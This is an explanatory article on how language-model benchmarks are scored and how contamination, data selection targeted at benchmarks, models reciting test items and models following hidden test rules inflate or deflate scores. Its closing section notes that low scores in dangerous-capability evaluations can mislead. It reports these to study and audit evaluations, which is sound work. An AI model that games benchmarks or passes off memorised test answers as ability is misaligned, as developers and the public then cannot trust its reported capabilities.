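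OpenAI suspected that ordinary models "cheat" on benchmarks, like a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past papers. To test this, the researchers used ImageNet's training examples to fit a linear classifier, a simple formula that chooses a category using weighted sums of the features CLIP extracts from an image. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy rose by almost 10 points, but its average accuracy on seven other datasets did not improve.

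This resembles the pattern in which scores on a benchmark's unseen items improve while scores on the control stay flat. The classifier used features CLIP already had, so the gain came from using them in a way that suited ImageNet. Someone who saw only the ImageNet scores would have thought the adapted version was clearly better at recognizing objects. The average over seven datasets doesn't support that conclusion, though an average can hide gains on some datasets and losses on others.

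It is less clear whether avoiding ImageNet's training split is why CLIP held up well on the other datasets. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five possible causes, including the size of the training set and the use of language in training and testing. The diversity of the training data was the main cause, and the others contributed little or nothing.

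They also built ImageNet-Captions, which pairs ImageNet images with their original text from the photo site Flickr. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) tested CLIP-style models trained on it. Although these models classified images zero-shot, they typically lost more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted datasets, so zero-shot testing doesn't make a model robust if it learned from a narrow source. CLIP models with broader training data lost some of their robustness when researchers fine-tuned them on ImageNet, but kept a significant part of it.

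CLIP's robustness also depends on how the images change. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirmed CLIP's advantage on naturally different images but found no advantage over comparable ImageNet models on ImageNet-C, which consists of artificially corrupted ImageNet pictures.

### How testers turn probabilities into answers

Fine-tuning teaches a language model to give answers in the form a benchmark expects. Without it, the tester needs another way to find out which answer the model favours, and there are four common ones.

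The simplest compares two whole sentences. A model like GPT-3 gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the logarithm of a sentence's probability is the sum

log *P*(*w*₁ … *wₙ*) = Σ log *P*(*wᵢ* | *w*₁ … *wᵢ*₋₁).

The sentence with the higher total counts as the model's choice. RoBERTa and ALBERT predict hidden tokens instead, so testers hide each token in turn and add up the log probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens. This sum is called a pseudo-log-likelihood.

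Using whole-sentence scoring without fine-tuning, Abramson and Emami found that RoBERTa-large chose the right noun in 70.8% of WinoGrande's training items and ALBERT-xxlarge in 76.7%. Both models had scored below 60% on development items in the masked-word test. But WinoGrande's filter had rejected most of the training items as too predictable. On the original Winograd schemas, whole-sentence scoring gave only two or three points more than the masked-word test, so the easier items probably explain most of the difference on WinoGrande.

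For a question with several possible answers, testers can instead compare the probability the model assigns to each answer given the question. This puts long answers at a disadvantage, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. GPT-3's testers usually compared the average per token. On three benchmarks, they divided each answer's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:", which removes the advantage of phrases that are common everywhere. They chose this rule because it gave better results on the development items, so even this zero-shot test was slightly fitted to the data.

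Lettered options avoid the problem of length. The prompt lists the possible answers as A, B, C and D and ends with "Answer:", and the tester compares the probabilities of the letters. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a competition on knowledge of Arabic and Islamic culture, scores models this way to avoid the length problem. However, the model also needs the small, separate skill of matching each letter to its answer.

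The procedures can give different results for the same model. For example, a model might be asked "Why does a metal spoon feel colder than a wooden spoon in the same room?" with two options: A, "It is colder", and B, "It draws heat from the hand faster". B is correct because both spoons are at room temperature. This example treats each word as one token, and the probabilities in the table are invented.

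| Scoring rule | A (3 tokens) | B (7 tokens) | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.027 | 0.0016 | A |
| Average per token (geometric mean) | 0.30 | 0.40 | B |
| Whole answer, divided by its probability after "Answer:" alone | 0.027 / 0.009 = 3 | 0.0016 / 0.0001 = 16 | B |
| Probability of the letter | 0.35 | 0.55 | B |

The model gets the item wrong under the first rule and right under the others, although the model is the same. A small model that hadn't learned to use lettered options might do the opposite, choosing the right wording but always picking the letter A.

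In the fourth procedure, the model writes freely and a program called a parser extracts its answer. This is closest to how people use chatbots, and it lets the model reason before answering. It is sometimes the only choice, because some models don't provide the probabilities that the other procedures need. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, reported this problem with Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and several reasoning models.

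However, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) notes that a rigid parser may miss a right answer inside a sentence such as "The correct answer is (c)". The paper favors comparing likelihoods, which gives the same result every time, whereas written answers can vary between runs. Comparing likelihoods also takes less computation, because the model can process a given answer in one step instead of producing it token by token (*From Understanding to Generation*, 2025).

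These choices can matter more than the differences between models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three extraction rules to one fixed set of written answers, and the score ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. It also scored one model on the same MMLU questions in four ways. Three gave scores between 75.20% and 77.20%. The fourth put the question in the model's chat format and used only the probabilities of the answer letters as the first token of the reply. It gave 21.10%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Perhaps the model would normally have started its reply with something other than a letter, so the letters' probabilities there carried little information about its answer.

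A zero-shot score therefore depends on the prompt and scoring rule as well as the model. Two zero-shot scores are comparable only if they use the same prompt and scoring rule, or if the tester has shown that the differences don't matter.

### What a few examples can teach

The GPT-3 paper places few-shot prompting between zero-shot testing and fine-tuning, according to how much task-specific data each uses. Fine-tuning typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, while a few-shot prompt for GPT-3 held between 10 and 100, as many as would fit in the model's context window.

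The examples in a few-shot prompt usually came from the benchmark's own training split, so the split still influences a few-shot score, but only through what a model can pick up from one prompt. GPT-3's results suggest that how much a model picks up this way varies a great deal.

| GPT-3's score | Zero-shot | One example | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |
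| CoQA (questions about a text, F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |

On LAMBADA, the gain seems to come mostly from the format. The missing word is always the last in its sentence, but ordinary text prediction doesn't include this constraint, so a model gives some of its probability to words that would continue the sentence. The few-shot prompt presented the task as filling in a blank, with examples in which one word completed the sentence. A single example in this format led to lower accuracy than no examples in the usual format, perhaps because one example isn't enough to make the pattern clear. The fill-in-the-blank format also lowered the smallest model's accuracy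 by almost 20%, so a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit from examples.

GPT-3's score on WebQuestions rose 27 points from zero-shot to few-shot testing. A hundred examples can't contain the answers to many of the test questions, so GPT-3 must have learned far more of the answers in training than its zero-shot score reflected. Brown, Mann and colleagues suggest that the zero-shot score was low because the style of the questions or answers differed from GPT-3's training text. The few-shot score was higher than the 37.4 of an 11-billion-parameter T5 model fine-tuned on the task, though a version of T5 with extra pretraining for such questions reached 44.7.

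Examples in the prompt could also reveal simple shortcuts. A prompt with twenty of VSI-Bench's counting questions would show that the answer is often "2". More complex patterns, such as those RoBERTa may have found in WinoGrande's 41,000 training items, are probably harder to learn from so few examples. The GPT-3 paper leaves open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one it has seen in training.

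### Grammar tests and BabyLM

Zero-shot scoring works especially well for testing grammar. A test item is a pair of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The test needs no instructions or answer format, and because the sentences share almost all their words, length and vocabulary have little effect on the comparison. BLiMP is the best-known English collection of such pairs, and EWoK uses similar pairs to test world knowledge.

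Both are part of the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition to train language models on roughly the amount of language a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes three tracks. Strict allows 100 million words of training text, Strict-Small allows 10 million, and a new Multilingual track covers English, Dutch and Chinese. Linzen, who proposed test-only benchmarks in 2020, is one of the organizers. The word limits also address his other complaint, that leaderboards didn't account for how much text a model had trained on.

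The organizers evaluate models both zero-shot and after fine-tuning. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists BLiMP, EWoK and a test of tracking objects in a story among the zero-shot tasks for the Strict tracks, and MNLI and a version of the Winograd schemas among the fine-tuned tasks. For the Multilingual track, *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) lists MultiBLiMP, which has grammar pairs in English and Dutch. The organizers also release hidden tasks shortly before the deadline so entrants can't prepare for them.

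The evaluation still includes fine-tuning because models this small have trouble learning from examples in a prompt. Asking one to label a pair of sentences as "contradiction" would therefore mostly test whether it understood the request.

Zero-shot testing and fine-tuning can lead to different conclusions about a training method. In *CLASS-IT*, Capone, Bondielli and Lenci (2025) trained small models to follow instructions and answer questions, then entered them in the 2025 challenge. This extra training brought small gains on the fine-tuned tasks, but not consistently on the zero-shot tests. The larger of their two model sizes also did better than the smaller one after fine-tuning, but had no comparable advantage on the zero-shot accuracy tests. Capone and colleagues suspect that instruction training made the models better at learning specific tasks and somewhat worse at general language.

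*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that models trained on dialogue and then with reinforcement learning scored at most 56.36% on BLiMP, a zero-shot test where guessing gives 50% and the baseline model scored 72.16%. Reinforcement learning hardly changed their results on the fine-tuned tasks, though these were also below the baseline's. Fine-tuned scores alone would have given little idea of how weak the models' grammar was.

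### Zero-shot labels on leaderboards

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search engines use these lists to find relevant documents. The main public leaderboard for embedding models, MTEB, combines a range of datasets, many of which have training splits that developers can use.

Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, describe how the leaderboard's maintainers responded. They ask developers which datasets they trained on and calculate a zero-shot score,

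*z* = 1 − *n*_train / *n*_total,

where *n*_train is the number of the benchmark's datasets used in training and *n*_total is the number it contains. A model trained on 2 datasets out of 40 would get 95%. On the older English version of the benchmark, the models at the top had reached their positions by training on its tasks, and Chung and colleagues warn that some lower-ranked models might generalize better.

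At first, the leaderboard by default showed only models with a zero-shot score of 100% and models whose training data was unknown. Users objected that this punished honesty, because it hid models whose developers admitted to using even one training split but kept those whose developers disclosed nothing. The maintainers dropped the strict filter and now show the zero-shot score as context for the results.

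Some developers adjust their averages themselves. In *Granite Embedding Models* (2025), IBM reports an additional average that leaves out MS-MARCO, a large set of search questions, "for a fair zero-shot comparison". Other developers had trained on MS-MARCO, but IBM had not, because of the dataset's licence. Leaving it out is reasonable, but it also benefits IBM, whose models were at a disadvantage on that dataset.

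The zero-shot score is coarse because a dataset counts as used whether the developer trained on a hundred of its examples or all of them. The score also misses training data that imitates a dataset without coming from it, and it depends on what developers know and disclose about their training data.

Another approach is to alter the test. Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, used a language model to paraphrase, lengthen, shorten or translate the texts in 32 datasets. On the English datasets, the top model dropped to fourth place, and scores fell by an average of 8.4 points, or 4.6 without the translations. The labels are still needed, because rewriting a dataset's texts keeps its topics and correct answers, so a model trained on that dataset may keep much of its advantage. A fairer comparison would use new datasets from sources that none of the developers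 had used for training.

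## Is a zero-shot test of a current model really zero-shot?

MTEB's maintainers can calculate a zero-shot score because developers tell them which datasets they used for training. The developers of leading chatbots mostly keep their training data secret, so even when a prompt contains no solved examples, a tester can't rule out that the model was trained on thousands of examples of the same task.

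Li and Flanigan (2023) named this problem in *Task Contamination*. It occurs when a model's training data included labelled examples of the task it is later tested on. The training data may not have included the test items themselves, so this isn't contamination in the narrower sense used so far. But it violates the assumption behind a zero-shot score, which is that the model has seen no labelled examples of the task.

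### How task examples get into a model

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant partly by fine-tuning it on instructions paired with good answers. Existing benchmarks are a convenient source of such pairs, since their training splits already have answers and only need rewording as requests. Developers did this openly for T0++, an open model from 2021, using dozens of public datasets. Testing T0++ on questions from one of those datasets is therefore an in-distribution test, even if the prompt contains no examples. OpenAI used part of the GSM8K training set to train GPT-4, which had a similar effect.

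Pretraining data can also contain task examples in new wording. Nemotron-CC, a public collection of web text for pretraining, has 6.3 trillion tokens, and a language model wrote 1.9 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. The model rewrote the best pages in five styles, and the results include question-and-answer pairs. If a page quoted a benchmark item, the rewrite may contain the same problem in different words. Researchers at Apple used this collection in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) and didn't try to remove test items from it, because the usual filters can't detect rephrased text.

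Reinforcement learning can also train a model on tasks like those in a benchmark, because it needs tasks that a program can grade, and good benchmarks are made of such tasks. In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, an agent gets a program that it can run but not read, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which offers 50 tasks built on the same premise, describes such tasks as valuable for reinforcement learning too, because their many automatic checks give a detailed reward. A developer could train on a few hundred similar tasks and then test on ProgramBench without having used any of its items. In experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, a training mixture with only 5% MuSR equivalents was enough to raise scores on unseen MuSR items.

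Even a developer who uses no task examples may fit a model to a benchmark by trial and error. According to RLHF Book's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, developers base every training decision its course covers on benchmark scores, from the mixture of data to which version of the model to release.

### Choosing pretraining text for its likeness to a benchmark

The Apple researchers studied what happens when developers do this deliberately. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), selects the web pages that most resemble benchmark questions and pretrains a model on them.

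They started with training examples from ten common benchmarks, including MMLU, TriviaQA and WinoGrande, and a sample of 10 million web documents. (LAMBADA has no training split, so they set aside a third of its test items for this purpose and tested on the rest.) For each example, the researchers used an embedding model to rank all the documents by similarity, then scored each document by its best rank:

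*S*ⱼ = maxᵢ *v*(*r*ᵢⱼ),

where *r*ᵢⱼ is the rank of document *j* for example *i*, and *v* is a function that gives more credit for a rank nearer the top. A page about why water boils sooner on a mountain could thus get a high score because of a single science question, even if it had nothing to do with the other examples. Rewarding documents for their average rank worked much worse. Models trained that way averaged 58.2 on the ten benchmarks, compared with 62.2.

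Because there were more than 14,000 examples, a document could reach the top tenth only by ranking in the top 0.002% for at least one of them, or about the nearest 200 out of 10 million.

Comparing every page in a collection of 24 trillion tokens with every example would have taken too much computation, so the researchers trained a small, fast classifier to tell the top tenth of the sample from the rest. They ran it on the whole collection and kept the 10% of the text that it rated highest. They didn't add the benchmark examples to the training text, and the chosen pages weren't near-copies of them. Even the top-ranked pages had a similarity of only about 0.5, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

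Models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, averaged 66.5 on the ten benchmarks with BETR, 64.8 with a strong existing filter called DCLM-Baseline, and 63.3 with no filter. Closing even these small gaps by other means takes a lot of computation. Across a range of model sizes, BETR needed only about 55% as much computation as DCLM-Baseline to reach the same scores.

The researchers also aimed BETR at one benchmark at a time, in shorter training runs of 140 billion tokens.

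| Benchmark used to choose the text | MMLU | TriviaQA | PIQA (everyday physics) | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0 | 25.3 | 74.1 | 69.7 |
| TriviaQA | 42.2 | 48.8 | 75.1 | 65.7 |
| PIQA | 27.0 | 17.3 | 82.6 | 66.8 |
| WinoGrande | 27.7 | 21.7 | 81.1 | 72.2 |
| All ten | 48.9 | 40.4 | 81.3 | 71.0 |

Each model did best on the benchmark that had guided the choice of its pretraining data. On MMLU, where random guessing gives 25%, the scores range from 27% to 53%, although the models have the same design and size and none was fine-tuned.

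Much of this improvement is real. A model that has read more pages about science probably knows more science, so BETR differs from teaching a model that the answer is usually "2". But the scores on these ten benchmarks become a less reliable guide to performance on other tasks. On 39 other benchmarks, the model trained with BETR targeting the ten averaged 44.2, while the model trained with the DCLM-Baseline filter, which it had beaten on the original ten, averaged 46.3.

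BETR gained almost nothing from access to the test items. Its average score was 62.4 when it chose text similar to the test items and 62.3 when it chose text similar to the training splits. Removing pages that matched test items lowered the average by only 0.2. So an official training split can affect a model's scores before fine-tuning begins, and a search for leaked test items would not detect this.

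The effect may be weaker in the largest models. The best share of text to keep rose from 3% for a training run of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to 30% for one of 10²³. The researchers fitted this trend with the formula

*F* = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × *C*^0.25,

where *F* is the percentage of text to keep and *C* is the number of operations. Taken literally, it reaches 100%, or no filtering at all, at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is hundreds of times beyond their largest experiments, and they warn that the formula may not hold near that limit.

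### Early signs

The problem is older than these methods. In 2022 HELM, a Stanford project that tested 30 language models on a common set of tasks, flagged which models had known contamination on which datasets and graded it as strong or weak. One of the models, T0++, had been trained on several of HELM's datasets. HELM could flag contamination only where developers or other researchers had published evidence of it.

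Li and Flanigan used release dates instead. They compared models' results on datasets released before and after the models' training data was collected, and found surprisingly better results on the older ones. Where task contamination was impossible, the models rarely showed a statistically significant improvement over a baseline that always gives the most common label. Newer datasets may be harder, so dates alone can't prove contamination. However, Li and Flanigan also found task examples by inspecting public training data and by prompting models to produce them. The models they tested were from 2023 or earlier, so the baseline comparison is weak evidence of what current models can do.

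Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of exposure by deliberately training models on benchmark data. Training on benchmark training sets alone produced a nine-point gain on MMLU. Training on leaked benchmark data could also lower a model's scores on tasks outside the leaked set, such as summarizing news and writing programs.

### Small changes to familiar tasks

In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which tests coding agents for the same problem. It uses 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering jobs, but changes the requirements or the starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. The reference solutions and tests are updated to match. An agent that can do the job should also solve the changed version, but one that has learned the original task may respond as if nothing had changed. Lo and Lo reported that such changes sharply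 reduced many agents' scores.

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in November with two Chinese models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. With only 89 tasks, each drop has a standard error of up to about seven points, so chance is unlikely to explain both.

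The altered tasks may also be more difficult, which is harder to rule out. An extra requirement gives any programmer another thing to get wrong, and the two models' scores fell by similar amounts, as they would if the tasks were harder. Results from human programmers, or from an agent known not to have trained on such tasks, would help distinguish the two explanations.

Researchers can also check whether a model's output contains information the model shouldn't have. Terminal-Bench gives agents jobs to do on a computer's command line and grades them with hidden tests. Schaeffer and Räuker reported in November 2026 that in 23.3% of Kimi K3.1's attempts, its output included rules found only in those tests, as though they were part of its instructions. This never happened with the previous version, Kimi K3. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, Kimi K3.1 still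 followed the old rule.

Qin and colleagues found a smaller but similar contrast on Terminal-Bench 4.0. While solving tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro produced apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi-K3 did so on 1. When the researchers wrote the start of the models' reasoning so that it continued with a list of instructions, the counts were 34 and 6 out of 66. On a task that asks for a harmony in the style of Bach, Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed the permitted range of all four voices, though the task doesn't specify any ranges.

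The model might have made an informed guess in that example, since music textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices. The automatic judge that decided what counted as a hidden rule may also have made mistakes. The gap between the two versions is better evidence, since guesses and judging errors should affect both. A rule that persists after the task contradicts it is better evidence still, because a model should drop a sensible guess when given an explicit instruction.

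### Base models that recite the test

Researchers often treat a base model, which has been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant, as a clean starting point. Qin and colleagues tested this assumption on four public base models and 20 benchmarks. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. A base model usually continues with more questions in the same format. The researchers checked whether these were real test items that appeared nowhere in the prompt. They counted a match only if the model reproduced the full question, any options or accompanying text, and the reference answer.

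| Share of test items recited in full | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

Baidu's ERNIE model wrote out HumanEval problems in their original order and reproduced the typo "examble", which coincidence can't explain. But a model can reproduce WinoGrande items without having memorized them, because they come in nearly identical pairs and a model that sees one in the prompt can write the other by changing a word. All four models have similar scores on WinoGrande, including the two that recited little from the other benchmarks.

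The researchers then recalculated each model's average over the 20 benchmarks with every recited item marked wrong. DeepSeek's model lost 1.5 points and Hy3 lost 1.3, but MiMo lost 5.0 and ERNIE lost 16.6, which took ERNIE from first place to last.

Counting every recited item as wrong is harsh, since a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorized. This adjustment cut ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91.2% to 17.2%. But ERNIE did not recite 19.9% of the items, and it solved 17.2 / 19.9 = 86% of those. It solved (91.2 − 17.2) / 80.1 = 92% of the items it did recite. If the two groups are equally hard, and ERNIE had not memorized the unrecited items too, memorization added only about five points to its score. Both assumptions are doubtful, the second because a model that recites 80% of a test has probably seen the rest. So the recitations prove that test items were in the training data,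 but they don't establish how well ERNIE would have done without them, or that it is the weakest of the four models.

### Why Epoch AI found so little

If developers fit their models to benchmarks, scores should be unusually high on the benchmarks they care about. The research group Epoch AI looked for this pattern with Google DeepMind researchers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on one scale by fitting the equation

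score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_*b* (*C*_*m* − *D*_*b*)),

where *C*_*m* is the capability of model *m*, *D*_*b* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, α_*b* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. They took nine optimized-for benchmarks and ten others, all created since 2024, and estimated the models' capabilities from each set. The estimates from the optimized-for set were only 0.12 units higher, equivalent to two or three months of progress at the rates they estimate for leading models. For a model near 50% on a benchmark as steep as WinoGrande, that is about three points. Random divisions of the same benchmarks often gave differences as large, with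 *p*-values from 0.1 to 0.37, so the result isn't statistically significant.

This sits oddly beside drops of 13 and 16 points on MaxxBench, but the two findings are compatible. One reason lies in the equation. Suppose that training on similar tasks raises every model's effective capability on a benchmark by the same amount δ. Then

(*C*_*m* + δ) − *D*_*b* = *C*_*m* − (*D*_*b* − δ),

so the fit can't distinguish a benchmark that everyone has trained for from one that is easier. It can detect optimization only to the extent that some models have benefited more than others.

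Ho and colleagues favoured models that weren't heavily optimized for one benchmark, to avoid distorting their capability scale. That is sensible for a study of long-term progress, but it removes some of the cases most useful for detecting overfitting. Their "optimized-for" label is also broad. It covers SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software, but not GSO-Bench, which tests making software faster. Training on many programming tasks could raise scores on both and leave no gap between them. MaxxBench compares two versions of the same task, so it can detect habits too specific to affect an average over whole benchmarks.

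The studies also cover different models. Epoch AI's analysis dates from late 2025, while Qin and colleagues describe a problem that worsened in the autumn of 2026. Even then it was uneven, since two of their four base models lost less than two points. Epoch AI's result is good evidence against the idea that reported benchmark scores had stopped agreeing with other tests of capability by 2025. It is much weaker evidence about whether a particular model's score on a particular benchmark is inflated.

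### Shortcuts that come from pretraining

Even if a developer could prove that a model had never trained on examples of a task or anything like them, a high zero-shot score could still rest on a shortcut. For example, GPT-4o scored 52.3% on MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images. Brown and colleagues scored 847 questions and counted refusals as wrong, so the figure is, if anything, a little low. With four options per question, a model would get the same score by knowing 36% of the answers and guessing the rest.

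Most of this success probably comes from general knowledge. For example, a question may show a diagram of a cell and ask what a named part does, which a model that knows biology can answer without the diagram. Brown and colleagues also compared three sizes of LLaVA-OneVision, an open model that pairs a language model with an image reader. On MMMU, its blind scores rose with the size of the language model, and the larger language model added more points than the images did. On VSI-Bench, blind scores stayed flat as the model grew.

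GPT-4o got only 34.0% of VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions right without the videos. A true zero-shot test prevents a model from using shortcuts it would have to learn from similar questions, but the model can still use general knowledge to answer. GPT-4o may also have recalled some of its MMMU answers, since MMMU includes questions from textbooks and college exams that could be in GPT-4o's training data.

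MMMU is meant to test both college-level knowledge and the ability to read images, so the blind answers are still evidence of that knowledge. But a developer who cites the full score as evidence of visual understanding is claiming too much.

### What an outsider can check

The easiest first check is whether the test items were written after the model's training ended. If they were, the model can't have trained on them. But new items made by an old method may still be in-distribution, so a recent date rules out leaked items but not task contamination.

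Testers can also alter familiar items, as MaxxBench does, provided they check that the new versions aren't harder. It would help to include some changes that should make no difference and some that should make the task easier. If scores fall even on the easier versions, difficulty can't be the reason. Where a benchmark has hidden rules, contradicting one of them in the instructions is a sharper test. For a benchmark with images or video, testers can withhold them and see how much of the score remains.

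Letting a model keep writing after its answer can give the most conclusive evidence, but it requires a base model or an interface that continues raw text, which many commercial chatbots don't offer. A recited item proves exposure, but a model that recites nothing may still have seen the item, because exposure doesn't always lead to recall. Qin and colleagues warn that finding no matches doesn't show that the training data were clean. Vetto points out that a model may have read a program's source code in pretraining and still be unable to reconstruct it from the program's behaviour.

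Developers can see far more than outsiders. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains why the company gave up on a benchmark it had released 18 months earlier. OpenAI had found flawed tests and signs of leakage, and concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark models had seen in training. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that outsiders should routinely demand this kind of evidence, under the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements that the tests assume, leakage checks, and a second score on a cleaner subset if one exists.

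Those checks would catch a model like ERNIE, but a model trained on text chosen by BETR would pass them. It would have no memorized test items to reproduce, and the choice of text would raise its scores on a cleaner subset too. An audit trail would therefore also have to list the benchmarks that a developer used to select training data. Without that list, outsiders can at best test the model on many tasks that developers rarely report and see whether it still leads.

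## When does a zero-shot score understate a model, and does equal fine-tuning correct it?

Hidden training on a task can make a zero-shot score too high, but other problems can make it far too low. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model has a published score of 0.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel trained it on one solved problem and then on the test questions without their answers, and it scored 40.5%. A single solved problem can't have taught it much mathematics, so most of the ability was probably there already.

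Some researchers therefore propose train-before-test, which means giving every model the same fine-tuning before testing it. They assume that developers have already trained their models for tasks like the benchmark's to different degrees, and they want to even out the difference. Their proposal is almost the opposite of Linzen's advice not to fine-tune on the evaluation benchmark.

### How an able model can fail

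A zero-shot score can understate a model's ability when the model hasn't learned the benchmark's format. In MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark of clinical decisions, a model is given a patient's history, examination, laboratory results and scans, and has to name one of four conditions. Google's Gemma-3-1B got 21.9% right, less than the 25% expected from guessing. After Wang and Heckel trained it on one diagnosed case of each condition and on other cases without their diagnoses, its score rose to 42.3%. The score of MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%.

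A scoring procedure can also mark a model wrong on questions it can answer correctly. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested Gemma 2 9B on the science questions in ARC-Challenge with 12 versions of the instructions. When they scored it by comparing the likelihoods of the answer options, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answers and a second language model checked them against the correct ones, average accuracy was 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. Gemma could answer most of the questions under every version of the instructions, but likelihood scoring often understated this ability.

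A parser can also do the check. On MATH, one that recognized equivalent mathematical expressions gave results about as steady as the language-model judge's.

Better scoring doesn't remove all the sensitivity, however. Human annotators checked a model's answers to 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The model was always right or always wrong across the 12 versions on only 52% of the questions. An average score can therefore stay steady while many individual answers change.

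### How much the wording matters

Researchers have reported that prompt wording and layout can greatly affect few-shot scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites differences of up to 76 points for Llama 2 13B from small changes in prompt format. According to *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the separator between the solved examples can shift accuracy by 30 points.

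More capable models still have this sensitivity. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways that should not affect the right answer, and tested models zero-shot. Each figure in the table is for whichever of these changes hurt the model most, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Fall in score, in points | Typos and spacing | Characters added around the prompt | Added personas or explanations | Paraphrases |
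|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A single change to the prompts altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases. Most of these changes made the prompts messier than the originals, so the drops in score are better evidence that clean benchmarks overstate how well models handle messy input than that they understate ability. Paraphrases are a better test of whether the original wording happened to lower scores, and they made little difference to three of the four models in the table.

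In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a problem can help a model solve it or cause it to fail. They used one language model to reword 500 problems from each of three benchmarks and another to discard rewordings that changed the answer, which left about 20 per problem. Mistral-7B solved 9.0% of the MATH-Hard problems as originally worded, but 46.6% in at least one wording. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems as originally worded, but only 38.2% in every wording. In general, weak models gained more from rewording than they lost, while the reverse was true of strong models.

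These figures exaggerate the effect because each model had many chances to succeed or fail on each problem. With an independent 9% chance of success on each of 20 wordings, a model would solve 1 − 0.91²⁰ = 85% of the problems at least once. With a 95% chance on each, it would solve only 0.95²⁰ = 36% of them every time. So Mistral's 46.6% doesn't show that it could reliably solve nearly half the problems. Some rewordings may also have been faulty, since Thakur and colleagues didn't compare the automatic checks with human judgment.

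A developer's choice of prompt can raise or lower a model's score. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six small embedding models with about 40 prompts for each of 11 datasets. The default prompts for the BGE models gave unusually low scores on some datasets, while Qwen3's default gave an unusually high score on one. Most models' reported scores were above the median for their prompts. The researchers recommend testing several prompts and reporting the spread, which makes it easier to spot a prompt that gives an unusually low score but doesn't help a model that is unfamiliar with the task.

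### Why safety evaluators fine-tune

A misleadingly low score matters most when someone is testing for dangerous abilities. A safety evaluator may want to know whether a model could help carry out a cyberattack after a determined user has adapted it, which can include fine-tuning if the weights are public or stolen. A poor zero-shot score is weak evidence that the adapted model would fail, because the original model may have refused or the prompt may have worked poorly for it.

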